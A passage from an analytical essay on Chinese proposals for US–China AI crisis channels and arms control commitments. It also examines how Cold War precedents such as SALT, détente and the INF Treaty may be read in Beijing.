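Some Chinese writers use the same history to argue for AI talks. In June 2026 Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy published a collection of essays, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. One contributor, Qi Haotian of Peking University, wants the two countries to draw on the superpowers' hotlines and nuclear agreements. He would give an AI channel a narrow job, which is to establish whether a dangerous malfunction is real, faked, contained or spreading. In the first hours, each side would send only a few facts:

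- when the incident happened and which sector it affected
- how confident the sender is about who or what caused it
- any signs that someone faked it
- what the sender has done to contain it

This is more specific than anything the two governments have announced about the channel they agreed on in September.

Dong Ting of the Tsinghua center starts from the Cuban missile crisis, when one of Khrushchev's messages to Kennedy took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode. She notes that the later US–Soviet hotline didn't settle any basic dispute but gave leaders a few hours' breathing space during several wars. She proposes a similar hotline for convincing AI-made videos, so that the US and Chinese governments could consult before either responded in public.

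A third proposal resembles the 1972 US–Soviet promise not to interfere with each other's satellites. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, suggests that Washington and Beijing explore commitments not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command systems. He would also consider a ban on putting nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles. He reads the Chinese government's arms control white paper of November 2025, the first with a chapter on space, cyberspace and AI, as a move toward a more active role.

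None of these writers asks China to accept a ceiling on its AI. Qi thinks that neither side is likely to make concessions on military AI, and that both could "win the race but lose security". Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese government, went further at an event in Washington in April 2026, where he and the AI researcher Yi Zeng called for global efforts to regulate AI and even slow it. Ryan Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, told The Economist that Chinese worries about AI safety are a performance meant to make the Americans look bad. The Tsinghua center does commissioned research for the foreign ministry and published its essays in English, so it probably hoped to influence Americans. The proposals may still be sincere, and an American negotiator could easily test them by accepting one.

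### How the American precedents might land

Americans cite SALT to show Beijing that restraint is safe. But Chinese readers can read the same story as one in which the Soviet Union held out until it had caught up. Because China now trails in AI, the example is at least as good an argument for waiting as for restraint. Détente has a similar problem, since the trade that Ge admires depended on Congress, which soon withdrew it.

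The INF Treaty is a worse choice because the Chinese government already has its own account of where Gorbachev's decisions led. According to the German Marshall Fund's *China is Losing the New Cold War*, Chinese government think tanks put much of the blame for the Soviet collapse on Gorbachev, who they say was not ruthless enough. In a 2013 speech that the party journal *Qiushi* later published, Xi blamed ideological confusion, the rejection of Lenin and Stalin, and a party that had lost control of its army. An American who tells Chinese officials that pressure brought Gorbachev to the table also reminds them that he later lost power and his country collapsed.

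In 2020 Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy, said that the United States knew how to "spend the adversary into oblivion". He hoped the threat would bring China into talks. It might make Beijing wary of an expensive race, and the German Marshall Fund article argues that China is already entangled in one it can't sustain. But if Beijing thinks the United States wants it to collapse, it has little reason to expect that a treaty will satisfy Washington.

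The evidence only partly supports this. Beall's story is one remark from an unnamed person, and McGuire is arguing for a policy. The military textbook, Ge and Wu are much better sources, but they cover nuclear weapons, and Americans chose which of their pages to translate. The Economist reports that Chinese experts tend to see AI as "more nuclear power than nuclear weapon". If so, they may not think any missile treaty is relevant to AI.

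China's conduct is easier to observe than its officials' opinions of Gorbachev. It has agreed to a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons, a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, but has refused any ceiling on its nuclear forces. One would expect this from a government that had taken Ge's advice, but also from any country with 600 warheads facing one with 3,700, even if none of its leaders had read about the Soviet Union.
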